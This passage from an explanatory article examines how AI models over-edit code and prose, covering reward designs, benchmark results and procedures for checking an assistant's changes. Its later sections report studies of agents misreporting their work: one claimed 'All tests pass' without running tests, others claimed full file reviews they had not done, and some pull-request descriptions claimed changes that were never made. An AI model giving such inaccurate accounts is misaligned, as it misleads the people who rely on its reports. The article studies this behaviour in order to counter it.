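r = 0.1 − excess, if the fix passes the tests

r = −0.2, if it fails

The fix with an excess of 0.18 would earn 0.1 − 0.18, or −0.08. If the model had replaced 20 unneeded tokens instead of nine, the excess would be 0.40 and the reward −0.30, which is worse than failing. A working fix with an excess of 0.3 would earn the same reward as a failed repair. GPT-5.4's working fixes averaged an excess of 0.327 with the plain request, so on average they would earn slightly less than a failed repair.

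The table compares the trained models on the kinds of bug used in training and on 20 other kinds. The last column shows their scores on LiveCodeBench, a general programming test on which the untrained model scored 32.6 percent.

| Training method | Passed, familiar bugs | Passed, unfamiliar bugs | Excess, unfamiliar bugs | General programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on reference fixes | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
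| Fine-tuning on its own small fixes | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| DPO | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

Fine-tuning on reference fixes taught the model to undo the particular kinds of damage it had seen, and cut its general programming score by almost half. The model's tiny amount of excess editing is misleading because it counts only the minority of unfamiliar bugs that the model fixed. Reinforcement learning gave the best combination of working fixes and small edits, and did not harm general programming.

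The harsh penalty for large edits doesn't seem to have made the model worse at fixing bugs. With a reward for passing the tests and no penalty for size, it passed 73.5 percent, with an excess of 0.189. On these tasks, staying close to the original also helps the model find the right answer, because everything except the planted bug already works.

The main benefit of reinforcement learning was less unnecessary editing. Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison with exactly one bug per program and included the untrained model, which had a pass rate of 74.5 percent and an excess of 0.089. Reinforcement learning hardly changed the pass rate, at 75.3 percent, but cut the excess to 0.024.

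The training also reduced excess editing on real bugs in another language. Zhu and colleagues tested the models on the single-function bugs in Defects4J, a collection of bugs from Java projects. The 4-billion-parameter model fixed 7.4 percent of them before training and 7.0 percent afterwards, while its excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060. The 14-billion-parameter version went from 14.9 to 14.5 percent, and its excess fell from 0.105 to 0.074. These results are encouraging, but they cover only the few bugs that such small models can fix.

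### Several bugs, other rewards and other models' code

Chai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, planted up to four one-line bugs in each program so they could measure precision and recall as well as the pass rate. Precision is the share of changed lines that were needed, with some allowance for slightly longer fixes, and recall is the share of bugs fixed. They told every model to make minimal edits. DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, at 79 percent, but its precision was only 45 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 76 percent with a precision of 72 percent. These figures somewhat understate the models' performance, because the researchers removed the programs that most models had fixed perfectly.

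The researchers also let models try again after seeing which tests had failed. This raised pass rates but generally not precision. Test results can show that something is still wrong, but not that the model changed too much.

In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence that training can cause over-editing. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model by reinforcement learning, first with a reward only for correct fixes and then with an added penalty for large edits. The table shows the share of attempts that were correct and the share that were correct with an edit no larger than the reference fix. Verilog is a language for designing computer chips.

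| Training | Python, correct | Python, correct and small | Verilog, correct | Verilog, correct and small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Reward for correct fixes | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Reward with size penalty | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

Training the model with a reward for correctness that ignored the size of the edit made it better at fixing bugs but much worse at leaving the rest of the code alone. In one example, a function rounded 14.5 down and −14.5 up when it should have done the opposite. Swapping two rounding commands would have fixed it, but the model rewrote the function and introduced new errors with negative numbers and empty inputs.

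The penalty compares the model's correct attempts with one another, so it doesn't need a reference fix. It applies only when enough of the attempts at a program succeed, which prevents the model from learning to keep edits small before it can do the repair. The gain was much smaller for a 3-billion-parameter model on Verilog, where the share of small, correct fixes rose from 34 to 37 percent.

*CROCODIL* (Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models change other models' code more than their own. Five models wrote their own versions of Rust functions, and each model then made the same requested changes to every version. The four open models made smaller edits to their own code in 14 of 16 comparisons, though only seven of the differences were statistically significant. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no such pattern. The open models' result fits the earlier finding that models rewrite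 human prose more than AI prose, and it suggests that models over-edit partly because they tend towards their own habits. One model renamed a variable from `tmp_dir` to `td` while making an unrelated change.

Zhong and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B, the model that edited most heavily, with a reward that multiplies a similarity score by a score for working code. Its edits shrank by roughly half or more, and it passed more tests on other models' code. But it returned about 20 percent of the functions unchanged, and it often failed to apply a new name throughout the code.

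The reward may be partly responsible. Code that builds and passes its old tests gets 0.6 of the 1 point for working code, even if it lacks the requested change. An unchanged function that meets those conditions therefore earns a reward of about 0.6, because its similarity score is nearly 1. A perfect edit earns 0.75 if it is as large as the developer's and 0.60 if it is twice as large by the paper's measure, so the model gains almost nothing by attempting the larger edit. Zhu and colleagues' reward avoids this problem because an unchanged buggy function always fails.

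### When a wider change is right

A small fix isn't always the best one. A programmer fixing one bug in a function may find that the function's design will keep causing others. Refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) can then save work later. Even the 60 lines from GPT-5.4 might prevent a crash on bad data.

Real projects also need changes that a benchmark with planted bugs leaves out. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) examined successful fixes for reported problems in Python projects. The fixes came from 18 recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The median model changed 2.3 times as many lines as the human developer had. But 61 percent of the extra edits added or changed tests and 13 percent were documentation, both of which many reviewers would welcome.

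Goel and colleagues then undid each block of code changes separately and reran the tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded. On average, 11 percent of a model's blocks and 14 percent of a developer's were unneeded. A second check also counted a block as needed if it made the program behave like the developer's version. This reversed the comparison, with 7.5 percent unneeded for models and 3 percent for developers. The second check favors developers because their version is the standard, while the first misses useful behavior that the tests don't cover, so it is still unclear whether current models over-edit more than people do in large projects.

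Both results show why line counts alone are a poor basis for a complaint. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) adds that long, explicit code can be easier to review than short, complicated code.

However, wider changes don't necessarily improve the design. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) reports that when agents were repeatedly asked to refactor, only 7 to 21 percent of their changes were recognized forms of restructuring, such as moving or renaming code. The agents also added more code than they removed. Unrequested changes can also cause failures. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a request to add one option to an astronomy program. A 24-line change passed the hidden tests, but a 32-line change from a system in which models criticize each other's work failed them after removing a setting that the request hadn't mentioned.

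The objection is strongest when the developer has asked for a better design. If the request is to fix one bug, the assistant can make the small fix and propose the refactoring separately, as it would with any other problem outside the request. The developer can then test and accept each change on its own. A model can also trim a large patch after it has been written. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) defines that task as making the patch smaller and simpler without breaking it.

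### What carries over to prose

The preservation instruction also applies to prose, but it may prevent more good corrections there. In code, a planted bug is definitely wrong, and the tests fail if the model leaves it in place. Whether a learner's phrase is wrong is often debatable, so a model told to be careful may leave it alone. This probably helps explain why banning paraphrase prevented so many good corrections in Karpo and Chernodub's experiments, while pass rates rose in code.

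The training results are harder to apply to prose, which has no test suite. A grammar checker would accept both "may" and "will". The table shows the reward from Zhu and colleagues applied to the traffic sentence, with a grammar check instead of tests and distances counted in words.

| Version | Grammar check | Excess | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Passes | 0 | 0.10 |
| Overstepping | Passes | 0.12 | −0.02 |
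| Unchanged | Fails | Not used | −0.20 |
| Reworded | Passes | 0.38 | −0.28 |

The reworded version keeps the writer's claim but scores worst, below a sentence with three uncorrected errors. The overstepping version, which misreports the results, comes second because this reward does not account for meaning.

Prose also often has no single smallest edit. Adding one letter to "The council has no approved the rule" can turn "no" into either "now" or "not". Code can have several small fixes too. On unfamiliar bugs, the model trained on reference fixes produced a smaller repair than the reference in 21 percent of the cases it solved. But any repair that works passes the tests, whereas only one correction of the council sentence matches what the writer meant.

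Undoing one change at a time works only partly for prose. In the overstepping version, restoring "may", "some" or "yet" doesn't bring back a grammatical error, so the method correctly flags all three changes as unneeded. Changing "show" back to "suggests" does bring back an error, so the method classifies "show" as needed, although "suggest" would have been enough. The method finds unneeded edits, but it doesn't show whether a needed edit went too far.

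Planting errors may be the most useful technique to borrow. Researchers could take finished texts whose authors are happy with the wording, remove some apostrophes, change "effect" to "affect", and ask a model to correct the result. Because the original shows the wording the author wanted, researchers could count any change beyond fixing the planted errors as unneeded, without asking an annotator to guess what the author meant. This would work best for slips with one obvious correction. It wouldn't show how a model handles a garbled sentence in a real draft, where no correct original exists.

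## Checking the changes before accepting them

Instructions and training reduce unneeded edits but don't eliminate them, so someone still has to check what an assistant changed. The reviewer needs to see the old wording beside the new, because a sentence still reads well after "may" becomes "will", and the change is easy to miss when rereading only the edited text.

### A checking procedure

A writer can follow these steps by hand, and a product can run the first three automatically.

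1. Keep the original, and have software list every difference between it and the edited text. Programmers call this list a diff, and Word's Compare command makes one for ordinary documents.
2. Undo every change outside the permitted scope. If the request covered only the third paragraph, the reviewer can reject changes anywhere else without reading them.
3. Sort the remaining changes by risk, and read first those that touch numbers, names, negation, hedges or quotations.
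4. Judge each of these changes by the four questions that separate a correction from a change of substance.
5. Read the result through once, because changes that work separately can clash.

Suppose the writer of the traffic sentence asked the assistant to fix only errors and got back the version that oversteps. The comparison lists six changes, sorted here by risk.

| Change | Why it needs checking | Decision |
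|---|---|---|
| "may" to "will" | Hedge | Reject |
| "some" to "many" | Quantity | Reject |
| "yet" deleted | Hedge | Reject |
| "suggests" to "show" | Strength of the evidence | Change to "suggest" |
| "accident" to "accidents" | Low risk | Accept |
| "its" to "it's" | Low risk | Accept |

These decisions produce the minimal version. The reviewer has to type "suggest" by hand, because with only "accept" and "reject" buttons they would have to choose between a grammatical error and an overstated claim.

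Software can sort edits using a list of risky words, but it should check each edited sentence in full. A checker that looked only for an added or deleted "not" would have missed the edit that swapped the perks and cons of self-driving cars. Flagging any edited sentence that contains a negation is safer. Automatic detectors of changed meaning can help move an edit up the review list, but they miss too many changes to justify removing an edit from it.

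Numbers need checking even if the edited version looks right. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), which concerns how models summarize documents, has a label for summaries that silently replace a document's claim, such as one that gives "2+2=4" when the document has "2+2=5". A model could silently "correct" the doubtful percentage in the traffic note in the same way.

### Why the comparison has to come from software

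Chat assistants often end an edit with a summary such as "I fixed a few typos." The model generates the summary in the same way as the edit, so the summary can leave out changes or describe some that were never made. Comparison software compares the original text with the edited one and lists every difference, including any missing from the summary.

In *GEE! Grammar Error Explanation with Large Language Models* (Song, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 had to explain every correction in 30 German sentences, using the original and corrected versions. It covered 60 percent of the corrections, and about a third of its descriptions of the changes were wrong. In one case, it reported that a word had moved when it hadn't. When Song and colleagues also gave it a list of the changes, coverage rose to 82 percent and the share of wrong descriptions fell to 14 percent. Current models would probably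 do better, but it still makes sense to have software find the changes and the model explain them.

Most recent evidence comes from coding agents, models that work through a programming task and then report what they did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such reports with the logs of real sessions. The typical session had 59 actions, and the average report mentioned about one in eleven. A short report has to leave things out, and many of the missing actions only read or searched files. False claims are a bigger problem. One agent reported "All tests pass" although its log showed no test run.

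Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the work it had done. An editing model told to correct only errors might report that it had done so even if it had made other changes.

A model's assurance that it checked everything is also weak evidence. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, by asking them to review sets of files. In 68 percent of runs, the model didn't look at every file. In 80 percent of those runs, its final response either claimed a full review or didn't mention that the review was incomplete.

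Descriptions of finished code changes seem more reliable. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 sets of changes agents submitted with a description. They flagged 1.7 percent of the descriptions as clearly inconsistent with the code, though their detector missed nearly half of the mismatches in a test sample. Of 432 full or partial mismatches they classified by hand, 45 percent claimed changes the agent hadn't made, and 22 percent understated what it did.

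*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) reports that agents' descriptions generally agree with their changes. The paper measures this agreement partly with embeddings, so it may miss a single false claim in a description.

None of these studies had a current model describe its own corrections to prose, so the error rate for such descriptions is unknown. Even if it is low, comparing the two versions with software takes almost no effort and doesn't depend on the model's account being accurate and complete.

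### Three ways to present the changes

An assistant can return a full rewritten text, mark its changes in the original, or offer suggestions one at a time.

| Design | What the writer sees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full rewritten text | Only the new version | The writer has to find the changes |
| Tracked changes | Every change, marked in place | One click can accept them all |
| One suggestion at a time | Each change, with a choice to accept or dismiss it | Slow, and a comma gets as much space as a claim |

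*AI-Resilient Interfaces* (2024) gives three reasons why people miss choices an AI made for them. The interface may hide the choice, for example by showing only the rewritten text. The choice may be visible but hard to notice, like one changed hedge among 50 marked comma changes. Or people may not realize there was a choice, as when the AI corrects "suggests" to "show" and that looks like the only possible correction.

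In *Beyond the Chat*, Laban, Vig and colleagues (2023) tested an editor called InkSync. For each edit, its model returns the exact words to replace and their replacement. The software discards the edit if the words to replace aren't in the draft, and otherwise shows it in place for the writer to accept or dismiss. In a survey of 64 professionals before the tests, 17 percent said they copied a chatbot's new version whole, while most worked parts of it into their own draft.

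In the first test, 52 people corrected and personalized short emails. Those whose chatbot replied in a separate window left an average of 12.8 errors and informal phrases, while those whose chatbot put suggestions in the text left 11.6. That difference could be due to chance, but people found the suggestions in the text clearly easier to use.

In the second test, some of the model's suggestions about travel destinations were deliberately false. The 35 participants could accept or dismiss each suggestion, and they dismissed only 23 percent of the false ones. When InkSync marked suggestions that added new information and offered web searches to check them, people dismissed 44 percent. When they also did a separate audit of the finished email, they caught 73 percent.

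Showing edits separately is therefore not enough for people to judge them well. In one respect, the test was harder than checking one's own draft, because the participants probably knew little about Madagascar, whereas the traffic writer knows whether the evidence supports "will".

No study here compares all three designs on edits that change a writer's claims. Combining them seems sensible for a light correction. The product could show all the changes in place, let the writer accept the spelling corrections as a group, and require a separate decision on any change to a number or a hedge. If the writer asked for a heavy rewrite, nearly every word may be marked, so comparing the claims paragraph by paragraph is easier.

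### Whether people notice a changed meaning

People can miss even a reversal of their own opinion. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used a trick paper survey that reversed some of the moral opinions people had just given. Participants missed most of the reversals, and 69 percent missed at least one of two. Many then argued for the opposite of their original answer.

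*Self-delivered misinformation* describes a similar experiment in which researchers altered three of each participant's marks on a rating scale. When participants later discussed their answers, they left 39 percent of the alterations uncorrected, and 72 percent of participants missed at least one. Neither experiment asked people to look for changes, so a writer who is checking an edit should do better. But a writer who only skims the result is in much the same position as these participants.

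Some changes are also harder to see than others. In the experiments reported in Pegado and Grainger (2020), *On the noisy spatiotopic encoding of word positions during reading*, people comparing two short sequences of words found it harder to spot neighboring words that had swapped places than words that had been replaced. A swap can reverse a comparison, as the essay on self-driving cars showed, and software that compares the two versions detects it as easily as any other change.

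Smooth prose may make people less careful. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), researchers revising abstracts made far fewer edits to AI-written ones, mainly because the text read well. When they didn't know who had written the abstracts, they were also more confident in their edits to the AI-written ones.

General warnings don't seem to make people edit AI text more often. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, 1,501 people could edit AI versions of their political opinions but changed them only 23 percent of the time, although readers judged the AI-assisted writers to be more confident and more extreme. In a follow-up with 669 people, those who saw a notice that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme edited no more often than those who didn't.

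The warnings in *Beyond the Chat* probably worked better because each was attached to a particular edit, whereas a writer can't learn from a general notice that "AI can make mistakes" which edits to check. The tasks were too different for a firm comparison.

Writers also can't count on their readers to notice an assistant's changes. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), participants recognized only 43 percent of AI-altered posts as AI-altered. Spotting a changed claim is a different task, and a harder one for readers who never saw the original.

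None of these experiments tested how the number of changes affects attention. The nearest evidence is a small study, cited by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, in which four software engineers became less engaged as a task with a coding assistant went on. A writer with ten minutes can spend 30 seconds on each of 20 changes, but only three seconds on each of 200. Sorting the changes by risk lets the writer spend most of that time on the few that could alter a claim.

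### Damage over repeated edits

Checking matters more when a document goes through many rounds of editing. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, by Laban and colleagues, measured the damage using round-trip tests in which no one checked or repaired the document between edits. The tests covered 19 models from six developers and used 310 sets of documents and editing tasks from fields including accounting, recipes, fiction, music notation and programming.

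For each field, a program split the document into its parts and compared them with the original. In a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each counted for 40 percent of the score, and the tips for 20 percent. Writing "0.2 kg" for "200 g" did not lower the score, but changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowered it sharply. The table shows average scores out of 100.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 |
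|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT-5.4 with file tools | 89.2 | 75.4 | 68.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9 | 62.2 | 49.5 |
| GPT-4.1 with file tools | 84.4 | 52.8 | 40.4 |

On average across all 19 models, documents lost half their content to deletion or corruption. Python code was the only kind of document that most models kept almost intact, with scores of at least 98. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, reached that level in 11 of the 52 fields.

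The file tools probably lowered the scores partly because they gave the models more text to process. GPT-5.4 ran code more often than GPT-4.1, and its scores fell less when it used the tools. These tools were basic, so better-designed ones might help.

Scores were lower for longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 60 on those of about 10,000. Removing irrelevant files raised GPT-5.4's usual score from 71.5 to 77.8.

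About 80 percent of the total loss came from occasional large failures, in which a pair of edits lowered the score by at least ten points, so a few clean rounds are weak evidence that the next will be clean. The weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly corrupted it. Corruption is harder to notice because the document keeps its expected length and layout.

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test with simple tools. It adds that products can reduce the damage by checking the work between steps, but doesn't measure by how much. The benchmark's tasks were far larger than a light edit.

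### Comparing with the first draft

Small changes can accumulate during light editing too, because in each round the assistant treats the previous output as the writer's own text. In this invented example, a writer asks for three rounds of polishing in separate conversations.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| First draft | The rule may reduce accidents in some cities. |
| Round 1 | The rule can reduce accidents in some cities. |
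| Round 2 | The rule can reduce accidents in cities. |
| Round 3 | The rule reduces accidents in cities. |

Each round makes one small change that a reviewer might let through, but together the changes turn a possibility in some cities into a general fact. After round 1, nothing in the text shows that the writer wrote "may", so a later round is unlikely to restore it. If each round independently had a 3 percent chance of changing a claim, the chance of at least one change in 20 rounds would be 46 percent.

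Comparing each version only with the last one hides this drift, so the reviewer should also compare it with the first draft. *ACE* (2026) describes an AI slide editor that compares the imported presentation with its current state. If the writer is also revising the text, this comparison will include changes the writer made or approved. The software can mark those as approved, but it shouldn't hide them, because a writer can approve three small changes without wanting their combined result.

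Checking the changes requires a saved copy of the text from before each round of edits. Xiao (2026), in *Who Asked for This?*, presents Reactant, a tool that saves each request and the text before and after it. The model also has to list the words it added, deleted or replaced, and the software accepts the list only if applying those edits to the old text produces the new text exactly. Edits that pass this check can still be wrong. Three colleagues used Reactant for four months, but Xiao doesn't report whether it helped them catch more mistakes.

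Reactant also lets the writer mark which part of a passage the model may edit, and lock words it must keep exactly. Locks suit quotations, figures, definitions and carefully negotiated sentences. Software can enforce a lock by checking after each edit that the locked words are still there and rejecting the result if they aren't. But a lock doesn't protect the meaning of the surrounding text. For example, a model could leave "may reduce accidents" untouched and put "It is now certain that the rule" in front of it.

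Comparing only the visible words can also miss damage to the file. *DocOps* (2026) reports that agents often make edits that look reasonable but break formulas, bookmarks or heading levels, or lose hidden sheets. For spreadsheets and formatted reports, the comparison should cover the file's structure as well as its text.
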